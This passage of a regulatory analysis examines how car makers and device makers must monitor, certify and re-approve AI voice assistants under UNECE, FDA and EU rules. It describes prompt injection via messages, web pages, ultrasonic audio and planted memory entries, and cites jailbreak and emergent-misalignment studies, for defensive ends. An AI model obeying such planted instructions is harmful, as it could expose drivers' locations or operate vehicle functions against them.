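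Some signs of an attack do not depend on the content. If a hired car produces 300 refused calls in an evening, someone in it is probably practising, so monitoring can catch the trial-and-error stage of an attack if the attacker uses a real car. A new memory entry made straight after the assistant reads a web page is also worth checking. However, a log of transcripts can miss an attack through the microphone. If ultrasonic sound added the words "and share my location", the transcript would show them as if the driver had spoken them, and only the original recording could prove otherwise.

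### Where privacy limits the logs

Recording everything said in a car for years would make Halden's forensic work easy, but it would be hard to defend. Under paragraph 7.2.2.4, the capability to detect attacks by analysing vehicle data must respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers, "particularly with respect to consent". The clause also refers to paragraph 1.3, which now concerns replacement parts. This reference is probably left over from an earlier numbering, since the provision on privacy law is paragraph 1.2.

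Consent is complicated in a car because the person who accepts the terms may not be the one speaking, and Jonas, whose message the assistant reads, has not agreed to anything. General privacy law still applies under the regulation and can protect both him and the driver. The logs are also an asset to protect. For the driver hiding from a former partner, a stored record of destinations is as dangerous as the attack it was meant to expose, especially if the two still share an account.

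Halden could keep a short record of every tool call on its server, including the call's source label and the layer's decision. The car could store the full text in encrypted form for 30 days and send it only if the driver agrees after an incident. For flagged messages, the car could send a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. If 300 cars send the same code within an hour, Halden knows that someone is sending a hostile message in bulk, without having read the message. Fingerprints don't help much against a stalker who writes to one driver, and changing a single word produces a different code.

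Under this scheme, Halden may be unable to reconstruct an attack if the driver refuses to share the text. UNECE requires both forensic data and respect for privacy but does not specify how manufacturers should balance them, so two authorities could accept quite different logs. The provider's own copies need limits too. ETSI's standard requires operators to explain how they use, access and store users' data, for example whether employees review it or developers retrain models on it. Halden can explain this only if the provider has committed to how it will handle the data.

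### The yearly report and the threat of withdrawal

At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the outcome of its monitoring to the authority or technical service, including relevant information on new attacks, and confirm that the mitigations in its vehicle types are still effective. For the rule that keeps the headlamps on, Halden can confirm this by showing that nobody has changed the software and that the tests still pass. To confirm it for the filter, Halden must run new attack tests.

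The authority must verify the manufacturer's reports and, if necessary, require the manufacturer to correct a measure that no longer works. It may check at any time whether the conditions for the certificate still hold, and must withdraw the certificate if they don't. It may also withdraw the certificate if a report or response is inadequate.

Withdrawal is a heavy penalty for a poor assistant because it also calls into question the approvals of cars without one, so an authority will probably demand a correction first. The threat still has some use because Halden's security staff can cite it when a product team wants to postpone a fix.

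Halden must also inform the authority of changes that affect the relevance of the certificate, and the authority decides whether new checks are necessary. If a company's CSMS was certified when its assistant understood 50 fixed commands, and the company then switches to a rented language model, it must deal with new kinds of suppliers, attacks and logs. The certificate remains formally valid for up to three years, so the authority may learn how outdated the processes have become only if the company reports the change.

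### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate adds

The provider may offer Halden a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence. The standard, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI: its policy, responsibilities, risk assessments, assessments of the effects on people, and internal audits. An annex lists controls on subjects such as suppliers, data and event logs. The organisation records which controls it applies in a statement of applicability and must justify those it leaves out. None of the controls sets a maximum success rate for prompt injection.

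ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the rules for the firms that issue these certificates, including the competence their auditors need. Better auditors are less likely to base a certificate on a superficial visit, but they still audit how the manufacturer manages AI and do not certify the model.

Anyone who receives such a certificate should read its scope first. Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models from several companies; Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A car maker that used Transcribe for speech recognition and Bedrock for the language model could truthfully have said that both services were in scope. But the certificate covered only Amazon's management of the four services. Most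 of the decisions that determine whether a text message can open a window were outside its scope, because it did not cover the car maker's own instructions, tools and filter, or the work of another company that had trained a model offered through Bedrock.

The provider's certificate can't replace a CSMS, even if its scope is wide. The authority does not issue it, and Halden does not hold it. ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI in general, including unfair or unreliable results, but not threats to cars over their whole life. Losing the certificate would not directly affect any vehicle approval. Halden can still use it to shorten its inquiries, because a provider with audited procedures for incidents and suppliers has already answered some of the questions that arise under paragraph 7.2.2.5.

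### How medical device rules connect process and product

American medical device law also sets requirements for a maker's processes, but it provides no separate security certificate for them. Section 524B requires the maker of a cyber device to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide a software bill of materials (a list of the software components). The FDA's cybersecurity guidance of February 2026 connects these duties to the quality management system that device makers must already run. New federal rules for that system, based on the international standard ISO 13485, took effect the same month.

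The guidance recommends that an application include a threat model, a security risk assessment, a description of the architecture and test reports. For penetration tests, such as those on an infusion pump with a voice interface, the FDA wants to know how independent and expert the testers were, and the scope, duration, methods and results of their work. In the vehicle system, the authority looks for a testing process when it assesses the CSMS and for test results when it assesses the car. Regulators examine both process and product in each system, but the FDA's reviewer finds the manufacturer's plan for responding to later attacks in the same application as the test reports.

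The guidance addresses device software in general and prescribes no test for prompt injection. The FDA listed threats specific to AI in a separate January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, including poisoned training data, stolen models, leaked data, and inputs crafted to make a model produce a wrong prediction. That last category better describes a scan altered to mislead a diagnostic program than a sentence that an assistant obeys. A pump maker has to apply general duties to a new attack, much as Halden does. The bill of materials helps little, since it may list a rented model only by name and version.

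### The criticism that process certificates become paperwork

David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor of offensive cybersecurity and chief executive of the security company Mayhem, made this criticism in 2025 when Help Net Security asked him about the Óbuda and Oslo study. In his experience, car makers reduce Regulation No. 155 to a written report, many of their developers hardly know what the standards contain, and management gives developers no mandate to act on them. He called enforcement weak and gave Audi as an example, saying its cars shipped until at least 2024 with known-vulnerable software such as FreeImage, an image-processing library that no longer has a maintainer.

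If he is right, a CSMS certificate for Halden would show that someone had written a procedure for hostile messages, but the engineers who built the assistant would never have seen it. His evidence is limited. He cites conversations with unnamed manufacturers, and his company works in software security, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject as well as expertise. The Audi example is more concrete, but a vulnerable library breaches the regulation only if the resulting risk requires a response and the maker fails to give one.

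For vehicle types first approved before 1 July 2024, UNECE allowed a manufacturer that could not have developed the type under a CSMS to show instead that it had adequately considered cyber security. The concession also covers later extensions of those approvals. Some of the cars Brumley had in mind may have been designed before the processes existed, so they are weak evidence that the processes fail, though they do show that a manufacturer can hold a certificate while selling older designs that never went through the certified process.

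Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 automotive software vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024. Their paper appeared in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026. About 45% of the vulnerabilities had a high severity rating, according to Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, and McRae puts the critical share at 16%, up from 5% in earlier research. The share traced to external software was 36.2%, nearly three times the earlier figure. The researchers also scanned 20 open-source projects related to cars and found 827 vulnerable libraries, which suggests that FreeImage is not an isolated case.

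These numbers do not show that certification has failed. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü reports in *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik* that only 17 automotive flaws from the period appear in the American government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, and that the study cannot determine what share of cars is open to attack. Reports also rise when more people look for flaws. A certified manufacturer that searches its software properly will find flaws that an uncertified one misses, so a working CSMS could increase the count. An earlier paper by Basu and Staron, *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025), counted 1,663 vulnerabilities from 2018 to September 2024 and found that those in embedded software had been falling since 2022 while external ones rose. This could mean that processes improved inside the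 car and were neglected outside it, but it could equally mean that researchers turned to easier targets.

Newer figures have the same problem. The security firm PCA counted 265 new automotive vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2026, 105% more than a year earlier, and judged that 88% of them needed no special tools or long preparation to exploit (Lagonsin, 2026, *Automotive cyber vulnerabilities surge 105%, PCA says*). None of these counts compares how long each manufacturer took to fix reported flaws before and after certification, which would be a better test of the CSMS.

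Even certified software needs continuing work. For *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026), researchers at Télécom SudParis scanned operating systems used in cars for known flaws. According to Help Net Security's *The automotive software vulnerabilities hiding in your dashboard* (2026), they found 1,203 in Automotive Grade Linux and 56 in a build of QNX Neutrino, which holds a security certification. Certification may well have helped keep the second number low, but the difference also reflects how much software each system includes and how many people examine it. One of the team's attacks disabled a service on Red Hat's and Tesla's software but failed on Android Automotive, so a listed flaw may not lead to a working attack. The researchers ran these tests in software containers on a bench, without the makers' hardware protections.

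Prompt injection is harder for a process to handle than flaws in any of these libraries. An engineer can compare a list of components with a public database every night and learn that FreeImage has a known flaw. That comparison would miss a language model's tendency to follow planted text, because the tendency is not a faulty version of a component. Halden's process could deal with every listed vulnerability on time without ever examining its assistant, and its records would not show the omission.

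The best reply to Brumley is that only a process can respond to an attack nobody knew about at approval. The authority cannot test in 2026 for a technique that someone invents in 2028. Monitoring may catch it, and a person with the power to switch off a tool can limit the damage. Lynk & Co sent out its headlamp fix by the day after the crash, which suggests that its response worked. But its design process had let the fault through, and the fix came too late for the driver who crashed.

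This reply justifies requiring processes, but not trusting a certificate that rests on documents alone. An auditor could choose an attack published since the last visit and have Halden produce records showing when it learned of the attack, who assessed it, which tests it ran and when it changed the product. Or the auditor could send a harmless planted instruction to a test car, without warning the monitoring team, and measure how long it takes anyone to notice. If nobody notices, the authority has grounds to ask whether the conditions for the certificate still hold, and UNECE lets it ask at any time.

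## When the model changes after approval

Every test result and rule table in Halden's approval file describes the assistant in one state, but the assistant will change. Drivers want new functions, Halden corrects mistakes, and the model provider withdraws old versions long before the cars are scrapped. How a change affects the approval depends on a few phrases in two UN regulations and on whether anyone at Halden knows it has happened.

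### What can change, and who knows about it

Training a language model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. New weights are the most obvious change, but an assistant can also start to behave differently while its weights stay the same.

| What changes | Who changes it | Who knows | Does software in the car change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the small onboard model | Halden, through an update | Halden, and the driver through the update notice | Yes |
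| Cloud model behind an unchanged name | The provider | The provider, and Halden only if the contract requires a warning | No |
| Provider | Halden | Halden and both providers | No, if Halden's server keeps the same link to the car |
| System prompt | Halden's assistant team, sometimes also the provider | Whoever made the edit, and anyone who reads the change log | No |
| Tools | Halden | Halden | Only if the car cannot yet carry out or permit the command |
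| Retrieved content | Anyone who writes a web page or a message | The writer | No |
| Stored memory | The assistant, the driver, or an attacker through the assistant | Often nobody | No, although the data may sit in the car |

The cloud model is the hardest to keep track of. Providers commonly offer a model under both a general name, which points to the newest version, and a dated name, which points to a fixed one. If Halden's server uses the general name, the model can change during a drive. The car's own software would not change, so a workshop would find no trace of the switch.

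Afroze and colleagues found with their smallest model that rewriting the system prompt can matter as much as changing the weights. An employee who edits Halden's prompt to make the assistant friendlier could change how it responds to hostile text without updating the cars.

No manufacturer could notify an authority of every new web page its assistant retrieves, so retrieved content has to count as input to the approved design, not part of it. Memory is harder to classify. A note that the driver likes the cabin at 21 degrees is input, but a note planted by an attacker that makes the assistant send the car's position to an outsider works like a new standing instruction, though only in that car.

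### What an update does to resistance

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) measures how models change under the same name more cleanly than most later studies do. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same dangerous questions, wrapped in the same jailbreak, to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100% and then 96%. A customer who tested only in March could not have known that the results would still roughly hold in June for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4.

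A newer model may resist prompt injection much better than the one it replaces, or hardly better at all. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted injection only slightly better than Gemini 3.7 Flash, a difference that could easily be chance, while the stronger Gemini 4 Argon did far better. Attacks developed against the old model may also work on the new one, since many attacks carry over to other models.

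An update can also pass its maker's own tests and still be bad. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 after mostly good results in pre-release tests, but the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. This was not a security fault, but a car assistant that always uses the newest version would pass a security fault on to drivers just as directly.

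Halden may also change a model itself by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, such as spoken requests about heating and navigation. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. Halden is unlikely to train on sabotaged code, but harmless examples can also weaken a model's safety training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* and found that safety scores varied surprisingly after trivial changes to the fine-tuning procedure. Although they measured general safety rather than resistance to injection, Halden would be rash to assume that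 a fine-tuned version resists hostile messages as well as the version in the approval file.

### Notice and extension under UN Regulation No. 155

Under paragraph 8 of UNECE Regulation No. 155, the manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification of the vehicle type that affects either its technical performance with respect to cyber security or the documentation the regulation requires. The authority may decide that the modified type still complies with the existing approval. Otherwise it carries out a complementary assessment and, where relevant, asks the technical service for another test report. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval. The authority gives each extension its own serial number and reports it to the other countries that apply the regulation.

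Paragraph 8 sets no deadline for the notice and does not specify whether a manufacturer may release the change before the authority has answered.

The wording suits a new gateway or an extra radio chip but is less clear for a model in a data centre. On a narrow reading, Halden has to give notice only if the vehicle type changes, which a new cloud model doesn't do. On a broader reading, Halden also has to give notice if a new model makes the risk assessment or the test results in its file untrue, because the change has then affected the documentation.

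The sentence refers to modifications "of the vehicle type", which supports the narrow reading. The broader reading fits the rule's purpose better, since an authority can hardly supervise the risks from external systems if its file describes a model that no longer answers drivers. Halden would be wise to notify the authority, although a competitor that didn't could defend its decision on the narrow reading.

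The broader reading also gives Halden a reason to write a vague file. A file that names a dated version of the model becomes wrong with each new version, while one that mentions only "a large language model supplied by a third party" stays true even if Halden replaces the model every week. An authority can prevent this by insisting on the exact version and its test results, which it may do because it has to refuse approval without sufficient information.

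The supplement that GRVA adopted in September will add paragraphs 8.2 and 8.3, which cover fitting extra equipment, not model changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, equipment with negligible cyber security risk would not invalidate the original approval, nor would ordinary non-automotive devices that take only power from the vehicle. The manufacturer would have to list whatever it left out of the assessment for this reason. For more serious conversions, the accompanying guidance requires a new approval unless the manufacturer provides clear evidence that the original one remains valid. If authorities applied that default to language models, Halden would need a new approval for a new version unless it could clearly show that the original remained valid.

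### Software updates and the RXSWIN

UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates. In the EU it has covered all new car types since July 2024. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, it has also covered, since 7 July 2026, every new complete vehicle whose maker sends out updates after registration that affect approved characteristics.

Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* reproduces the original 2021 text, which requires the manufacturer to hold a certificate for its software update management system (SUMS). The system must include processes for checking each update before release. Halden has to establish whether the update affects any type-approved system or anything else the car needs for safe operation, whether it adds or enables a function that the car lacked at approval, and whether the old test results still cover the car. It then records the update's purpose, the systems concerned,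 whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. Drivers must be able to learn beforehand what will change. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

One reason for these checks is that software for one system can unexpectedly affect another. Driving Vision News' *Managing Software Updates for Smart Lights* (2026) gives the example of software that compensates for suspension movement. It can affect the aim of the low beams, which UN Regulation No. 48 prescribes, so an engineer who thinks of it as chassis software could miss an effect on the approval of the lights.

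Regulation No. 156 defines software as the part of an "Electronic Control System" that consists of digital data and instructions, and an update as a package used to upgrade software to a new version. The weights of Halden's onboard model are digital data in the car, so a new set is an update. When the cloud model changes, no package goes to the car, and the rented server is not obviously part of an electronic control system, a term the definitions don't explain. The regulation therefore appears not to apply to cloud changes, even if a change makes the assistant open windows it would previously have left shut.

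The regulation also provides for an RX software identification number, or RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so an R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to approval under Regulation No. 79, on steering. The manufacturer keeps a register that links each number to its software versions, with checksums that reveal any alteration. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the register. The manufacturer must change the number when it modifies approval-relevant software in a way that leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval.

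The RXSWIN was optional in 2021. The 01 series of amendments, which made it mandatory, became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a strict interpretation of the amendments from a paper for the working group's June session. Under that interpretation, each approval that the manufacturer assesses for an update to registered vehicles would need its own RXSWIN, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system.

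For assistants, the important question was whether Regulation No. 155 should also have a number. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a package that would add software identification to 13 regulations and create an "R155SWIN". In February, a representative of the car makers' association OICA questioned the value of adding the provisions to every regulation and warned of circular references, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). In April, the cyber security group put Regulation No. 155 in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark undecided text, and in June the group removed it. The official version of the package still included the regulation, so OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA asked in September for its removal, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*.

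The group's meeting on 3 September settled most of the points, but the wording on Regulation No. 155 needed revision (minutes in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). GRVA then asked for an amended package as an official document at its next session. Japan had meanwhile raised the more basic question of whether a manufacturer can make updates that affect an approval at all under a regulation that lacks the new provisions. On 20 November, Japan proposed that if a car does not store its RXSWINs, the manufacturer must provide a link from the car's software versions to the correct RXSWIN.

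If Regulation No. 155 still has no software identification number, Halden can replace the onboard model without changing any identification number, unless the assistant's software also counts towards another approval, such as lighting. A roadside inspector could then identify a car's steering software by its number but would find no number for its cyber security software. An R155SWIN would only partly solve this, because the definition covers software in the vehicle and the larger model runs outside it.

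### Five changes to Halden's assistant

The table applies both regulations to five changes. Neither regulation mentions language models, so the answers are interpretations, and an authority could reach different ones.

| Change | Regulation No. 156 | Regulation No. 155, paragraph 8 | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New onboard model | Applies: Halden assesses and records the update and informs drivers | Notice appears due; the authority decides on reassessment | How much a model must change before it affects security performance |
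| New cloud provider | Nothing appears due | Notice appears due, because the supply chain and the test results change | Whether a vehicle type can change when no vehicle does |
| Silent update of the cloud model | Nothing appears due | Notice appears due once Halden finds that its file is wrong | What Halden owes for the time before it finds out |
| One added tool | Applies if the car needs new software or a new rule | Notice appears due; reassessment is likely if the tool moves something | Whether opening an existing function to the assistant counts as a new function |
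| Altered memory | Nothing appears due | Nothing appears due | How to treat the same planted entry in thousands of cars |

The onboard model is the simplest case because Halden makes the change and sends out the package. The test report in the approval file describes the old weights, so the process for checking whether test results still cover the car should find that they don't. The authority may still accept the change without new tests if the enforcement layer has not changed and Halden's own results are good.

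If Halden changes cloud provider, it has to revise several parts of its file because it has a new supplier to manage, new contract terms, and attack results for a model it no longer uses. A first contract with a provider in another country might also affect the relevance of Halden's CSMS certificate. The authority could then question the change under another rule, even if it accepted the narrow reading of paragraph 8.

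Halden can't report a silent update it doesn't know about, so any duty to notify has limits. Suppose the provider replaces the model in March and Halden's quarterly test in May finds that four times as many attacks succeed. Halden must then respond to the weakness, and its file is wrong, but drivers have already spent two months using an assistant that nobody had tested. An authority could deal with this at the first approval, because a contract that lets the provider change the model without warning is a supplier-related risk that Halden has to manage.

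Suppose the added tool lets the assistant open the boot, which drivers can already do from Halden's phone app, so the car needs no new ability. If the enforcement layer runs on Halden's server, an employee can add the rule there without sending a package to the car, and Regulation No. 156 does not apply. If the layer runs in the car, the new rule has to reach every vehicle as an update, and Halden must go through the questions about new functions and old test results. Putting the layer in the car makes it easier to inspect but also brings new tools under the update rules. Halden's product team would probably prefer the server to avoid those rules.

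Memory entries change all the time, and reporting each change to an authority would not help the authority. If an attacker plants an entry, Halden should cover the attack in its monitoring and yearly report. But if Halden loads the same entry into every car, such as a list of preferred charging stations, it has in effect edited the system prompt and should treat the change that way.

### The FDA's plan for future changes

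Under the vehicle rules, the authority judges each change when it arrives. American medical device law allows a manufacturer to get some changes authorized in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which lists future modifications and how the manufacturer will carry them out. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) contains the final recommendations for software with AI.

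The maker submits the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews the two together, as Brown and Szewczyk, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application. The guidance is not binding, but the authorised plan becomes part of the device's description. A maker that departs from it may have an adulterated or misbranded device, which is illegal to sell. A change that is missing from the plan, or that fails the plan's tests, falls under the ordinary rules and in most cases needs a new submission.

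A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists specific, limited and verifiable changes. It also states how often they may occur, whether they are automatic or manual, and whether they apply to all devices or only some. The modification protocol sets out the data, retraining, tests with pass marks, and release procedure for each change. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

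All of these changes must stay within the device's intended use. In the FDA examples that Brown and Szewczyk summarise, a maker may retrain a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but not to predict something new. It may extend a tool for assessing skin lesions to other smartphones with good enough cameras, but not turn it into a product for patients.

None of these examples is a conversational assistant, so the outline below is for a hypothetical infusion pump that has one, running on a rented model. Nurses can ask the assistant about the infusion and have it read out notes from the hospital's records, but it cannot change the dose. Prompt injection would come through the notes.

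| Part of the plan | Entry for the pump's assistant |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Move to a later dated version of the same provider's model, at most four times a year, started by hand, for all pumps. Retrain the filter for hostile text monthly. No new tools |
| Protocol: data | 3,000 recorded requests from ten hospitals, and 430 attack scenarios that the provider and the filter team have never seen |
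| Protocol: retraining | The maker retrains only the filter. The provider trains the model, by methods the maker cannot describe |
| Protocol: tests | Limits on wrong answers and on successful attacks, and a check that the software blocks every forbidden tool call |
| Protocol: release | Fifty pumps for two weeks, then the rest. Notes to hospitals on what changed. Return to the old version if wrong answers exceed a set rate |
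| Impact assessment | The new version may understand accents better and obey planted notes more readily. Compare each version with the one the FDA reviewed, not only with its predecessor |

Comparing each update with the reviewed version, rather than with the previous update, prevents slow decline. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, four updates a year can make the model four points worse without any of them failing.

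The retraining entry is the weakest. In the patient monitor example, the maker retrains its own model and can describe what it did. The pump maker receives a new version in which any number of weights may have changed, so it can describe the results of the change but not the change itself. A reviewer could reasonably object that this description is not "specific". The pump maker's best answer would be that it limits what the model can do and tests every version on the finished pump, but it is uncertain whether the FDA would accept that.

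### Resistance as a pass mark

The FDA expects a plan to include cyber security validation, so the pump maker needs some rule for deciding whether a new model is secure enough. A fixed list of hostile notes would be the easiest test to write but also the least useful, given what Nasr and colleagues found about adapted attacks.

An adaptive test gives better evidence but is hard to specify years ahead. If the plan names an attack program from 2026, an update in 2029 has to pass only an obsolete test. If the plan calls for "the strongest available attacker", the maker decides what that means. One solution is to have an outside laboratory choose the attacker each year and run it against the old and new versions on the same scenarios. The new version passes if attacks succeed no more often than they do against the old one. This rule stays meaningful as attackers improve because both versions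 face the same attacker.

Comparing the two versions requires a large test. With 100 scenarios per version, a difference between five successes and ten could be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level, the maker needs about 430 scenarios per version, or somewhat fewer if it compares the results scenario by scenario. A test of that size would probably miss a rise from 5% to 6%.

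The relative rule also passes a bad model if the old one has become equally bad, so the plan needs an absolute limit as well. If the laboratory's new attacker beats both versions in half the scenarios, the update is blocked, and the maker also has to act under its plan for handling flaws after sale, because the pumps already in hospitals are vulnerable.

Resistance to injection can work as an acceptance criterion on these terms, but measurements of it are noisy and depend on who runs the attack. The check on forbidden tool calls avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the model. The plan could require every update to pass that check, and use the attack tests to reject versions that are clearly worse.

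### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems. Under Article 3(23), a change after sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the act's main requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current user. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are exempt.

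When a supplier replaces a rented model, the model is not continuing to learn in the ordinary sense, so the pump maker may not be able to rely on that exemption. It may not need the exemption, because the definition excludes any change that the maker planned in the initial assessment. A careful maker would describe future model versions in its documentation and keep to that description. The act gives less detail than the FDA on what the description must contain.

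Unplanned changes are more troublesome. Cyber security is among the act's main requirements, so an unannounced update that makes the pump's assistant easier to hijack could be a substantial modification. Article 3(23) does not specify who has to make the change, so the pump maker might need a new assessment because of its supplier's update, and would discover this only by testing. Like the act's other high-risk duties, these rules will not bind the pump maker before August 2028 and do not bind Halden directly.

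### Fixed versions and quick repairs

Halden can avoid silent updates by version pinning, which means calling a dated version of the model until Halden decides to switch. The test results then still apply to the model that drivers use. But pinning also delays improvements, and the history of car software suggests the delay could be long.

PerfektBlue is a set of four flaws in BlueSDK, Bluetooth software that OpenSynergy supplies to the car industry. The security firm PCA showed that a nearby attacker could combine them to run code on infotainment systems from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda. PCA reported the flaws in May 2024, and OpenSynergy sent patches to its customers that September. When PCA published its findings ten months later, in July 2025, some cars still lacked the patches, and at least one manufacturer had only recently learned of the problem. Volkswagen pointed out that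 an attack required the car to be in pairing mode and the driver to accept the connection, so the delay was less dangerous than it sounds.

Much of the difficulty in fixing PerfektBlue lay in the supply chain. A fix to BlueSDK must pass through component makers and car makers before it reaches a driver, and each company must integrate and test it in its own software. A cloud provider, by contrast, can fix a model for all its customers in an afternoon. By pinning the model version, Halden returns to the kind of supply chain that slowed the PerfektBlue fix.

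The comparison somewhat understates the case for pinning. A Bluetooth patch changes a small piece of code, and engineers can say what it fixes. A new version of a language model may stop one attack but make three others easier, and nobody can tell by inspecting the model. Accepting every new version immediately is therefore not equivalent to installing every security patch immediately.

Halden can pin the model and still react quickly if its emergency measures don't require changing the model. It can switch off a tool, tighten a rule or block a phrase while the same version keeps running, as Lynk & Co did when it restricted its headlamp command within a day. Meanwhile, Halden can run the provider's next version on test requests, with tool calls disconnected, and compare the results with those of the pinned version. The pin also needs an end date, so that unfinished testing can't delay the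 update indefinitely.

The approval rules could support this by treating changes that remove permissions differently from changes that add them. Halden could immediately release a change that only removes permissions and notify the authority afterwards, but it would have to wait for the authority's answer before giving the assistant a new power. This distinction could be proposed to the UN cyber security group, whose draft programme, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes a possible classification of software updates after registration. The distinction would need an exception for functions that drivers depend on, because in a car without a physical headlamp switch, removing the command that turns the headlamps on could leave the driver worse off than the attack would.

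A carmaker can pin a model version only until the provider withdraws it, which usually happens within a few years. A Halden built in 2027 may outlast several generations of models, and its owner has no say in the replacements. Halden should agree with the provider on a notice period longer than its own test cycle. It should also build the car so that the assistant falls back to a fixed list of simple commands if no tested model is available.
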